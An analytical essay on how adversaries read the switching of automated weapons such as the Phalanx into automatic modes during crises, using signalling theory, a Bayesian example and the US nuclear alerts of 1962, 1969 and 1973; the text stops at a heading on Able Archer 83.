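# Switching on automated military systems during a crisis, and how adversaries read it

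## What switching on an automated system can tell an adversary

Many military systems can act without waiting for a person. Warship guns and land-based air-defence batteries can fire at incoming missiles, and network software can cut off an intruder before an analyst has looked at the alarm. Outside a crisis, states often keep such systems off or in a setting that makes an operator approve each action. When war looks possible, they may activate the systems, which here means either turning them on or moving them into a mode that needs less human approval.

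An adversary that notices the system has been switched on may conclude that the other side is willing to fight, that it is preparing to strike, or that its leaders no longer fully control what their weapons will do. Most of the relevant theory is about troop mobilisations and nuclear alerts, and it only partly applies to a change in a software setting.

### Levels of human control

The Phalanx is a gun that the US Navy mounts on its ships as a last defence against cruise missiles. Crews can set it to find and engage missiles automatically, because the ship could be lost in the time a crew member needs to approve a shot (Leys 2018, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*). A human is in the loop if a sailor must approve every engagement. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, cited by the Arms Control Association in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*,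 this means a person must select and authorise each specific target. The human is on the loop if the gun's software picks the targets and fires while a sailor watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if there is no such supervisor. An automatic mode is any setting in which the system selects and engages targets, or launches a response, unless a human stops it.

There can be little difference between having a human "on" the loop and "out of" it. Leys argues that once engagements run faster than human reactions, a supervisor with a veto becomes irrelevant at best. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, objected to these categories because one weapon may give its software a lot of freedom in one task and very little in another, and the split can change during a mission. A ship might let software track and rank targets while the crew decides whether to fire, and even its crew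 may have no single answer to whether the ship is "in automatic mode".

The terms are also used loosely. US policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. That puts the last human decision at the moment of activation. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The US definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's autonomy directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A government that announced it had gone "autonomous" could not be sure its rival would know which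 setting it meant.

A leader may also switch on automated systems by raising an alert level for another reason. An alert level is a numbered readiness state, such as a DEFCON level in the United States, that triggers steps planned in advance, which may include several automatic settings. A stand-down is the return from a raised alert level or an automatic mode to the normal one.

### Being ready and being seen to be ready

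A captain who expects a missile in the next hour switches the Phalanx to automatic so that the ship survives. The captain doesn't need anyone outside to notice and may prefer that nobody does. A government might order the same switch so that the adversary will notice and think again. Only the government's order is a signal, meaning an action meant to change what the adversary believes, but an adversary watching on radar cannot tell the two apart.

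The signalling literature long focused mostly on the second motive, showing resolve. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples scholars usually give of states spending money purely to look determined and found almost no clear-cut cases. States with resources to spend prefer to improve their odds in a war or pay some of its costs early. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation that uses a game-theoretic model and two historical cases, treats mobilisation as a hedge that is most useful when a state doubts that deterrence will work, dislikes risk, and would fight noticeably better for having prepared. This description fits an automatic missile defence fairly well. An adversary can therefore reasonably start by assuming that activation is mostly about readiness, though this does not establish what the readiness is for.

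### Two ways to make a threat believable

Some activations are still signals. For these, the theory starts from the fact that even a state that would give in under pressure has good reason to say it will fight. Words alone therefore reveal little about resolve, the willingness to fight rather than concede. To be believed, a state must do something that an unresolved state would not.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a state can make a threat credible. One is a sunk-cost signal, in which the state gives something up at once, whatever happens later. Mobilising troops is the usual example, because the money is gone whether or not a war follows, and a state that cared little about the dispute would not have spent it. The other is tying hands, in which the state makes it damaging or impossible to back down later. Fearon had in mind leaders who stake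 their standing at home on a threat and would lose some of it if they retreated, but who lose nothing if nobody challenges them.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing when a threat works. But tying hands also brings a higher risk of war, because a leader who cannot retreat has to fight when the other side misjudges. Leaders do not bluff in either version, which Fearon admitted was a puzzle, since the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case.

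*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) used a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament to test whether decision makers read costly signals as the model assumes. Both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals affected how the politicians judged resolve. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), however, low-cost signals of either kind were no more credible than free ones, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to send a message by changing a software setting, because the change itself costs almost nothing.

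An automatic mode can still carry both kinds of cost. Keeping it on wears out equipment and crews, and exposes the owner to the risk of an accident every day. Quek calls costs that continue after the signal is sent "installment costs", and includes the risk of an accident or a loss of control among them, using the example of a nuclear base abroad. An automatic mode left running for weeks is a similar case, though an unusual one because the adversary and passing airliners bear part of the risk.

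Switching on an automated system can tie a state's hands by taking the decision to respond away from people. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, because crossing a set line then brings a response that nervous officials cannot hold back. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, list automated algorithms alongside laws as ways a state could commit in advance to how it will signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because a state that has improved its chances of winning has less reason to back down. A fleet whose missile defences are running has improved its chances in the same way. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing is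 possible.

Whoever switches on an automated mode can normally switch it off, so switching it on is a credible commitment only if it is hard to reverse. Leys gives a hypothetical in which the United States replaces its troops in South Korea with robots programmed to strike if enough North Korean soldiers cross the border. To convince the South Koreans that Washington would not call the robots off, the programmers would have to make them cut all contact with American commanders at the moment of attack. That would make the commitment more believable but also more dangerous, because a glitch or a large North Korean military exercise could then start a war.

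### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), who shaped much of the theory of nuclear strategy, describes a threat that needs no commitment to fight. He calls it "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener may or may not carry it out, and the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". An accident, a third party or a flaw in the decision-making process could determine the outcome.

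Schelling's main illustration is a military alert. Suppose American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union presses forward somewhere, and alerts on both sides make a false alarm or a triggering incident more likely. This can deter Soviet leaders even if they doubt that Washington would choose nuclear war over a minor provocation, as long as they see that the risk of war, intended or not, rises when they push and falls when they stop. Such a threat can arise as an unplanned by-product of ordinary precautions. One crisis that ends without war does not disprove the risk, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not prove the game safe.

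The purest example of such a threat is Schelling's imaginary black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner starts it and tells the Russians the exact odds that it will start a total war on any given day. It runs until they comply, and the owner cannot stop it. The odds have to be low because the box may start the war before the Russians have had time to comply. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, since an enemy gains nothing by waiting for the owner's nerve to fail. The real machine that most readily comes to mind is Perimeter, a Soviet launch system that commanders were to switch on in a crisis.

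Most automatic modes are a poor match for the box. A ship's gun on automatic is mainly a tripwire that fires if something comes at the ship and otherwise does nothing. Misidentified aircraft and faulty software add an element of chance, but nobody can state the odds. Leys notes that the owner of an autonomous weapon cannot say with certainty when it might fire first. Automatic mode can also be switched off. Schelling saw that if the threatener can stop the risky action, the opponent may hold firm and hope that the threatener gives up, which puts the two back in a war of nerves.

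### Seeing a mode from outside

Satellites can photograph tanks on railway wagons, but a naval gun and its software look the same whether the gun is in automatic mode or a sailor controls the firing. An outsider has to infer the mode from what the state announces, what else its forces are doing, and how fast the system reacts when something comes near. Reaction speed can be observed only after an encounter has begun.

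Sacks builds a framework around a scenario in which a defender sets up a naval blockade of unmanned vessels, switches them to autonomous mode, and tries to tell the approaching fleet that the vessels will attack anything that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the vessels behave predictably and whether the message gets through.

| | The attacker got the message | The attacker did not |
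| --- | --- | --- |
| The vessels behave predictably | "Tripwire Deterrence": both sides know what crossing the line brings | "Single-Side Uncertainty": only the defender knows |
| The vessels do not | "Tripwire Bluff": the attacker believes in a reliability that is not there | "Brinkmanship Deterrence": neither side knows |

Sacks considers Tripwire Deterrence the most stable of the four, and the bluff stable only until the attacker learns the truth. The resulting advice is to test autonomous weapons in the open, so that rivals can see them work. This argument rests on deterrence theory, without a test to support it. A public trial can show that the vessels do what their owner claims, but not which mode they are in on a particular night. States also have reasons to hide their trials, since a rival who watches them learns how to beat the weapon.

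Outsiders also cannot tell after a shot whether a system fired automatically. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, Moscow blames its automatic targeting, and nobody outside can check. Leys sees some good in this, because an unverifiable excuse gives both governments a way to de-escalate. A state can also say that it has gone back to manual control, but outsiders cannot see this any more than they could see the original switch, and sometimes the state cannot make the change. Leys imagines American robot submarines, cut off from communications, sinking a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire two weeks into a war. The usual remedy for acts that outsiders cannot interpret is confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as advance notice or a hotline, that make each side's conduct easier to read.

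### Three readings and the reply each invites

An adversary that reads activation as a sign of resolve is likely to respond cautiously, and may drop a demand or postpone a planned move. An adversary that cares as much about the dispute may instead match the step to show its own resolve.

The second reading is that the state is preparing to attack. A state about to strike first would want its air and missile defences on automatic beforehand, to limit the damage from retaliation, so a purely defensive system can be part of an offensive plan. An adversary that reads the step this way may disperse its forces, raise its own alert or, at worst, strike first. Slantchev's model gives this reading some support. In the 2004 draft of the paper, states that care little about the dispute do not mobilise, and those that care most mobilise so heavily that the opponent gives way. Those in the middle mobilise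 and then attack, so a moderate step may be a worse sign than a massive one.

A security dilemma arises here, as one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and prompt countermeasures, which look threatening in turn. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a state can make itself safer without making others less safe when defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Secrecy about autonomous weapons makes them harder to tell apart. Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous" when this difficulty is combined with an advantage to striking first. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how small initial chances of attack might grow through a "multiplier" as each side fears what the other fears. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first or by hurrying.

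The third reading is loss of control, meaning that the other side has let a machine or junior officers decide when to fire and may no longer be able to restrain them. The adversary may then keep its ships and aircraft well away, open a channel to ask what is happening, or treat any firing as a possible accident. It may also decide to destroy the system before it fires by itself. Schelling's argument implies that a state could even encourage this reading, since fear of an accident also deters. But a state can't count on its adversary accepting that a firing was an accident. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, using the automated Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. Washington called it an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate.

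*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear launch, predicts that automation will make a threat more credible, more alarming and more suggestive of an accident. One adversary can hold all three beliefs at once. If a state switches on a system for safety and the adversary responds as if to an attack, the result is inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation caused by a step that whoever took it did not expect the other side to read or answer that way. Sacks distinguishes this from accidental escalation, in which nobody intended the triggering event. Schelling's "inadvertent war" is broader and includes accidents, false alarms and madness.

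### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to estimate how much activation should alarm an adversary. In this example, which uses invented figures, the adversary initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the other side plans to attack. It believes that a state planning an attack would activate its automatic defences 90% of the time, and that a state concerned only with defence would do so 30% of the time.

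Picture 1,000 crises of this kind. In 50 of them the other side plans an attack, and in 45 of those it activates. In the remaining 950 it does not, but it activates anyway in 285. That makes 330 activations, of which 45 come from attackers:

45 / (45 + 285) ≈ 14%

The estimate has nearly tripled, though the likeliest explanation by far is still defence.

Now change one number. Defenders in this second world hardly ever use automatic mode, and activate in only 5% of crises. The attackers behave as before and account for 45 activations, while the defenders account for 47.5:

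45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49%

In the second world, the adversary sees the same act but now thinks an attack is about as likely as not. The results differ because attackers activate 3 times as often as defenders in the first world and 18 times as often in the second. The adversary's initial estimate also matters. If the crisis is already bad and the adversary puts the chance of an attack at 20% beforehand, activation raises that to 43% in the first world and 82% in the second.

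An attacker who wants surprise might leave the automatic mode off, or use it only as often as a defender would. In the second case, the adversary would learn nothing from activation, and its estimate would stay at 5%. The most important figure is how often defenders activate the mode, but the adversary can barely know this because crises are rare and modes are hard to see. It will probably guess, and if it is frightened, it will guess too low.

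A state can change that figure by its habits. If it openly uses automatic mode on ordinary patrols and in exercises, the adversary has less reason for alarm when it sees the mode again in a crisis. But routine use also makes switching the mode on weaker evidence of resolve, and makes it easier for a state to hide preparations for a real attack. A state that has kept the mode off for ten years and then turns it on will cause the most alarm, even if it does so only to protect itself.

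## American nuclear alerts in 1962, 1969 and 1973

The United States raised the readiness of its nuclear forces three times between 1962 and 1973, each time hoping, or at least assuming, that Moscow would notice. Although no machine made a decision in any of these alerts, they are some of the best evidence on how an adversary reads a sudden change in readiness, partly because a nuclear alert works a little like an automated system. One order sets off a long list of actions that staff officers wrote long before, and the official who gives the order may not know what is on the list. Much of the American record is now open, but the Soviet record is far thinner, and for 1969 it consists largely of what American intelligence saw Soviet forces do.

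### What a change of DEFCON sets in motion

The DEFCON (defense readiness condition) scale runs from 5, normal peacetime readiness, to 1, maximum readiness for war. At DEFCON 4, intelligence staffs watch more closely and bases tighten their security. DEFCON 3 puts forces above normal readiness, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993) calls it the highest state for peacetime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, can put one command at a different level from the rest, as they did in 1962.

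Planners attach steps to each DEFCON number in advance, so officials do not weigh them one by one on the day. For Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, a lower number could mean recalling crews from leave, loading weapons, sending aircraft to other airfields and putting more missile crews at their consoles. At a conference whose transcript was issued by the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency (DASA), one speaker used Pearl Harbor to show how the definitions had changed. In 1941 Washington had given Japan an ultimatum and was waiting for the answer, yet civil defence had not deployed. Under the newer definitions, the speaker said, such an ultimatum would by itself take the country to a condition in which all civil defence forces received notice.

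SAC went furthest in planning its responses in advance. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure under General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC in 1962. When radar detected unidentified objects, Power or a deputy chose one of scores of prepared war plans and flashed it to some or all of about 70 bases. Crews then flew towards their targets as far as a "Fail Safe" point while headquarters worked out whether the alarm was real.

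Sawada and colleagues cite DEFCON as an existing example of a rule that links a level of threat to costly, visible actions fixed in advance. An adversary who knows the rule can infer from the bombers in the air what threat Washington believes it faces. That inference is reliable only if officials choose the alert level according to the threat, and in 1973 they chose it largely for its effect on Moscow.

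### October 1962: Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would impose a blockade, which he called a quarantine. Earlier that day General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff and a former head of SAC, sent General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a list of further measures to deter any Soviet military response. LeMay wanted an eighth of SAC's bombers in the air at all times, B-47 bombers dispersed, American forces worldwide at DEFCON 3, and SAC in a "maximum readiness posture". The list appears in *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

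LeMay wanted the flights to build up quietly and the preparations on the ground to stay hidden until after Kennedy's speech that evening. Taylor wrote "OK" against most of the list but postponed maximum readiness until the blockade took effect. The Joint Chiefs cabled the order on 23 October, and Power carried it out the next day by going to DEFCON 2. According to the Archive, this was the only time that happened in the Cold War.

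This paper trail shows that Power had orders to raise the alert, though popular accounts sometimes say he did it on his own authority. Critics usually fault him for how he talked about it. On 24 October he addressed SAC's commanders by radio in plain English instead of code. He told them that the force was in an advanced state of readiness, that they should keep calm, and that anyone unsure what to do should check with headquarters if there was time. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, later described the broadcast as an unauthorised attempt to rub the alert in. But much of the message warned against mistakes, and a commander worried about accidents might have sent it with no thought of Soviet listeners. Soviet radio monitors could have understood it as a deliberate signal to them or as a caution to his own force.

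Soviet observers could also notice bombers flying long patrols, with tankers to refuel them, and others arriving at unfamiliar airfields. The readiness of the missile force was much harder to see. The Association of Air Force Missileers' *Cuban Crisis Chronology* (2012) describes crews ready to execute the war plan, but a crew waiting in a launch control centre looks the same from outside on any day. Soviet observers could also compare the bomber flights with the routine airborne alert that SAC had been flying since 1961, which was expanded during the crisis.

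Soviet leaders responded with caution. According to the CIA's *Your Briefings of the NSC Executive Committee*, which summarises what the agency's director told Kennedy's crisis team, Soviet forces were raising their readiness on 25 October and had completed their alert measures by the next day, without any significant deployments. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. His letter to Kennedy raised combat readiness as a source of accidents, complaining about an American aircraft that had strayed into Soviet airspace the day before. By then the Soviet leadership also faced a blockade and an invasion force gathering in the American south-east, and Kennedy had offered a pledge not to invade Cuba. Nobody has been able to determine how much the American bombers influenced Khrushchev's decision.

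### Coming down from DEFCON 2

SAC stayed on heightened alert after the missile dispute ended. On 12 November, while Washington was still pressing Moscow to remove its IL-28 bombers from Cuba, Kennedy asked the Executive Committee, the advisers managing the crisis, about the alert. Taylor answered that SAC was still at DEFCON 2 and other forces were at DEFCON 3. Kennedy thought the level might come down towards the end of the week. The State Department published the minutes as document 170 in volume XI of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963*.

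Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, advised against reducing the alert that day because Moscow would draw conclusions from it. "The Russians would know immediately if our state of alert was reduced," he said, according to the minutes. He also wanted SAC to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. He thought the air defence units should stand down too, but that Washington could not do this without signalling Moscow.

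Two weeks after Khrushchev had backed down over the missiles, the Americans were keeping an expensive alert going partly because of how ending it would look. If Soviet intelligence could see the American bombers go up, it could also see them come down, and during the dispute over the IL-28s it might take this as a sign that Washington no longer cared much. The same problem applies to any automatic mode that an adversary can observe. A government can switch it on as a precaution and later find that it can't switch it off without appearing to concede something.

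The alert was a costly signal of the kind Fearon calls sunk costs, and its cost kept rising. The Pentagon's comptroller later estimated that the whole crisis cost at least $165 million, or about $1.43 billion in 2013 dollars, with some spending still uncounted. The alert also wore out parts, which made it harder to sustain. A Soviet planner who knew how quickly B-52s used up spare parts could have guessed that SAC would have to lower its alert level fairly soon anyway.

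Khrushchev does not seem to have treated the alert as something to bargain over. In a message to Kennedy, also dated 12 November, he said that Moscow now required Washington to end the quarantine and the violations of Cuban waters and airspace. These demands did not cover SAC's bombers. Perhaps Khrushchev thought the alert would lapse by itself, or did not want to admit that it worried Soviet leaders.

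Washington lowered the alert as part of an exchange. On 20 November Kennedy lifted the quarantine after Moscow agreed to remove the IL-28s within about 30 days. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1962) reports that SAC then stopped the airborne alert, most of the B-47s went home, and commands received permission to return to DEFCON 5 unless they had a particular reason not to. Forces earmarked for Cuba came down more slowly. Taylor (1962), in *Memorandum from General Taylor to McNamara, December 26*, cited the departure of the IL-28s as a reason to return those forces to roughly normal readiness. Each American reduction came with a Soviet step that could explain it, which probably answered McNamara's worry better than a quiet reduction on 12 November would have.

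### October 1969: an alert without a message

President Nixon took office in 1969 wanting Soviet help to end the Vietnam War. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also thought it useful to seem dangerous. The National Security Archive (2023) describes this "madman theory" as the idea that adversaries would give way if they thought the Americans might be crazy and might go much further. In late September, Nixon made a planned telephone call while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, so that Kissinger could pass on Nixon's remark that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

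In October 1969 Nixon ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces in secret. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reconstructs the operation, officially called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, from the files of General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The steps had to cost no extra money, involve no consultation with allies, and have a plausible explanation in case the public found out, but Soviet intelligence had to notice them. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, told Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird that the steps should be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening".

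The test began on 13 October, when SAC grounded its training flights. The Pentagon called this a "stand-down", but it increased readiness. Crews can load and launch grounded bombers, so an air force that suddenly stops flying may be getting ready for war. Other measures followed over nearly three weeks. Ships kept radio silence, as many missile submarines as possible went to sea, and warships manoeuvred from the Gulf of Aden to the Sea of Japan. From 26 October SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers in an orbit over eastern Alaska, an operation codenamed Giant Lance. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the Air Force had ended its routine airborne alert only the year before, after a series of accidents. The Joint Chiefs ended the test early on 30 October.

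The commanders who carried out the 1969 alert did not know its purpose. Wheeler invited them to propose further steps, and some of what the Soviets might have seen came from their suggestions rather than from the White House. Admiral John McCain in the Pacific offered a list but advised against extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the risk to the aircraft. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) judged the operation both ineffective and dangerous, writing that it "produced the worst of all worlds". They describe officials who fought or ignored some of the president's orders, and commanders who carried out others more vigorously than intended because it suited their own organisations.

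Washington watched closely for a reply. Briefing notes for Laird, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, included questions about whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests and what impact they were having. On 20 October Kissinger told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that the operation was down to "producing little twitches" and had a 30 percent chance of success. Less than 90 minutes later he told another friend the chance was 10 percent.

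The reactions to the 1969 test were hard to interpret. When American ships arrived in the Gulf of Aden as part of the test, the Soviet navy reacted, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping the ships there. Two Soviet missile ships had turned round in the Red Sea on 21 October and headed for the area. But Somalia's president had been assassinated on 15 October, and a coup followed on the 21st. In *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), the CIA thought the Soviet ships were reacting to the American ones in a local crisis, unaware of a worldwide alert. The agency also had to allow for an American exercise called High Heels, a NATO exercise in the Aegean and a crisis in Lebanon. China had gone on alert too, and the CIA could not tell whether Beijing was reacting to the Americans, to the Soviets, with whom it was opening border talks, or to both.

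The CIA found only one Soviet activity that seemed clearly related to the test, and even that might have had other causes. Soviet leaders had not called a general alert, and the agency found no trace of the test in Soviet diplomacy or news media. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations*, issued on 28 October 1969, reported normal activity in the Soviet rocket, air defence, tactical air and ground forces. A Soviet destroyer was shadowing two American ones in the Sea of Japan, and a spy ship had left its station off Holy Loch, the American submarine base in Scotland, and seemed to be near the carrier *Yorktown*. The analysts assumed that Soviet photo interpreters had by then taken a first look at film from a reconnaissance satellite that came down on schedule on 25 October. That film could have shown Moscow a good deal, but not the armed flights over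 Alaska, which began the next day.

The reports do not show what Soviet leaders thought, since a government can be worried without moving its forces. But Nixon wanted Soviet help on Vietnam and did not get it. When Dobrynin asked for a meeting, Kissinger hoped it was the breakthrough, but on 20 October Dobrynin brought Soviet agreement to open talks on strategic arms and nothing useful on the war.

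If Moscow noticed the 1969 alert, it had no clear way to tell what the alert was about. Kissinger told Nixon's chief of staff that he had "signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese, and Burr and Kimball take this as good evidence that Vietnam was the reason. Some historians think Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) quotes the State Department's historians, who found "no definitive explanation" in the documents. If historians with access to the secret files cannot be sure what the signal meant, Soviet analysts had little chance of working it out. The requirement that the alert should not threaten anyone probably made this harder. An adversary that sees unusual activity but hears no demand, while several exercises are under way nearby, can reasonably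 take the activity for routine.

### The night of 24 October 1973

In 1973 it was clear what the alert was about. Israel was winning a war against Egypt and Syria, and its army had trapped Egypt's Third Army despite a UN ceasefire. On the evening of 24 October Kissinger, by now also Secretary of State, received a letter for Nixon from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev wrote that if the Americans would not act with Moscow to enforce the ceasefire, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. American officials took this to mean sending Soviet troops to Egypt. Soviet transport aircraft had also stopped their supply flights to the region, and some in Washington suspected that Moscow was freeing them to carry soldiers. Nixon had hoped Soviet analysts would make the same kind of observation about SAC's grounded bombers in 1969.

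Kissinger tried to reach Nixon at 9:50 p.m., but Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, said the president had gone to bed. Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials then moved American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3 in Nixon's name. Their main purpose, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, was to deter a Soviet intervention. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the historian Tim Naftali had found another reason in CIA briefings declassified much later: American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship heading for Egypt, apparently with nuclear weapons on board.

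Officials working after midnight in 1973 could use DEFCON 3 without designing a list of visible measures, as the Joint Staff had done in 1969, because a list already existed and every command knew it. But they could not direct the alert only at Moscow. News of it got out within hours, and American allies learned of it without warning. The National Security Archive has records of meetings at which they complained to Donald Rumsfeld, then the US ambassador to NATO.

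The Soviet side of 1973 is better known because participants wrote about it. A Foreign Ministry official who attended the Politburo meeting after the alert recalled in The Christian Science Monitor that Brezhnev was indignant and the leadership considered the American step irresponsible. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat, gave a fuller account in his memoir *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995). According to Israelyan, the Politburo had not decided to send troops, and its members could not understand why Brezhnev's letter had led to a nuclear alert. Some wanted to mobilise in response, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond and to let Nixon cool down.

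Israelyan was writing two decades later and had reason to present the Soviet leadership as sensible. Documents that have come out since are less flattering. Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, used Soviet papers in *Newly Declassified Documents Show Why the U.S. and the Soviets Came Close* to show that Brezhnev also asked the Politburo to consider further measures. He concluded that aggressive Soviet behaviour in the war was, in words quoted by Russia Matters, "simply a case of bad crisis management". On the night of the alert, Nixon was asleep and Brezhnev was exhausted. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote to Brezhnev on 29 October about the "extreme overstraining of your strength" and almost round-the-clock work (Andropov, 1973).

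The crisis eased within a day. Egypt dropped its request for a joint American and Soviet force, and on 25 October the UN Security Council voted for a peacekeeping force without troops from the permanent members. Brezhnev's reply to Washington that day spoke of sending a small group of observers and did not mention the alert. The Americans then lowered the alert at some commands earlier than at others. They had raised it over a possible Soviet landing, and once the UN force made that unlikely, they could lower it without seeming to give in.

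### Effects that leaders do not order

In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued from the American record that leaders who order an alert start processes they neither foresee nor fully control. Leaders think about the message they want to send and the alert level to order, while military commands carry out that order through thousands of actions under standing procedures. Some of these actions may look aggressive to an opponent or raise the chance of an accident.

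The aircraft in Khrushchev's letter of 28 October 1962 was an American U-2 that the Air Force had sent towards the North Pole to collect air samples for monitoring nuclear tests. The mission had nothing to do with Cuba, and nobody had thought to cancel it. On 27 October the pilot, who was navigating by the stars, got lost and flew into Soviet airspace over the far north-east of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the U-2, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it on its way home.

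In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan showed that ground crews in Alaska had replaced the fighters' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones because of the alert. The pilots could therefore have met Soviet aircraft while carrying weapons that only the president was supposed to release, and in practice little but their own judgement would have stopped them from firing. Neither Kennedy nor McNamara had decided on this. One office had kept a routine flight on the schedule, and crews had armed the interceptors under an alert procedure. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that at such a tense moment Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruding plane for a nuclear bomber.

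An alert can also make a false alarm more convincing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, wrote that the North American air defence command gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. If any two indicated an attack, the command could judge with confidence that one was under way. In a serious crisis, strategic intelligence might already indicate an attack, so a single faulty sensor could have been enough to confirm it. If Soviet warning centres worked in a similar way, an American alert would have made them more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

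Sagan left room for a president to order an alert, because bombers parked on a few runways are easy to destroy and leaving them there in a crisis could tempt an enemy to strike. But the American alerts had been relatively safe partly because Soviet leaders did not respond with a full alert of their own, and next time they might. The Union of Concerned Scientists has since proposed taking land-based missiles off high alert and deleting the plans for launching them rapidly, so that Washington would not put them back on alert in a crisis.

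### Whether the alerts worked

Many people think these alerts worked. Four days after SAC went to DEFCON 2, Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles out of Cuba. In 1973 Soviet troops never landed in Egypt, and Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) says that after the alert "the Soviets backed down", and a ceasefire followed the next day. On this view, the accidents are an acceptable drawback of a tool that works, and none of them led to war.

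For 1962 the claim is plausible, but the alert's effect cannot be isolated. The alert, the blockade and the invasion preparations all happened together, and Kennedy also gave Khrushchev two things he wanted by promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev was plainly afraid of war, but either fear of the conventional forces around Cuba or fear of Strategic Air Command (SAC) could explain everything he did.

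The claim that the alert deterred Moscow is weaker for 1973, because the alert could only have stopped an intervention if Moscow intended one. Israelyan's evidence suggests that it had not decided on one. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed Soviet and American participants for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), thought that the alert did little to resolve the crisis and was dangerous. Egypt's change of request and American pressure on Israel to spare the Third Army can explain the main events without the alert. Brezhnev's further proposals leave some doubt, because he may still have been considering other steps and might have taken one if Washington had seemed relaxed. The alert may have helped rule out an option that Soviet leaders were not keen on anyway.

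The safety record is no easier to judge, because an incident that ends well may show either that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Sagan has called this the "catch 22 of close calls", as the Hudson Institute recounts. The U-2's safe return in 1962 fits either reading. Schelling's point about Russian roulette applies here, and there have been only a few alerts.

As far as the available evidence shows, Soviet leaders did not treat any of the three alerts as the start of an attack. They raised their readiness without major deployments in 1962, made almost no response that American intelligence could detect in 1969, and decided to ignore the alert in 1973. Whether a government ignores an alert, as Brezhnev's did, depends on who is in charge and how frightened they are. In November 1983, some Soviet forces went on alert when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise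 called Able Archer 83.

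## The NATO exercise of November 1983 and the Soviet warning program

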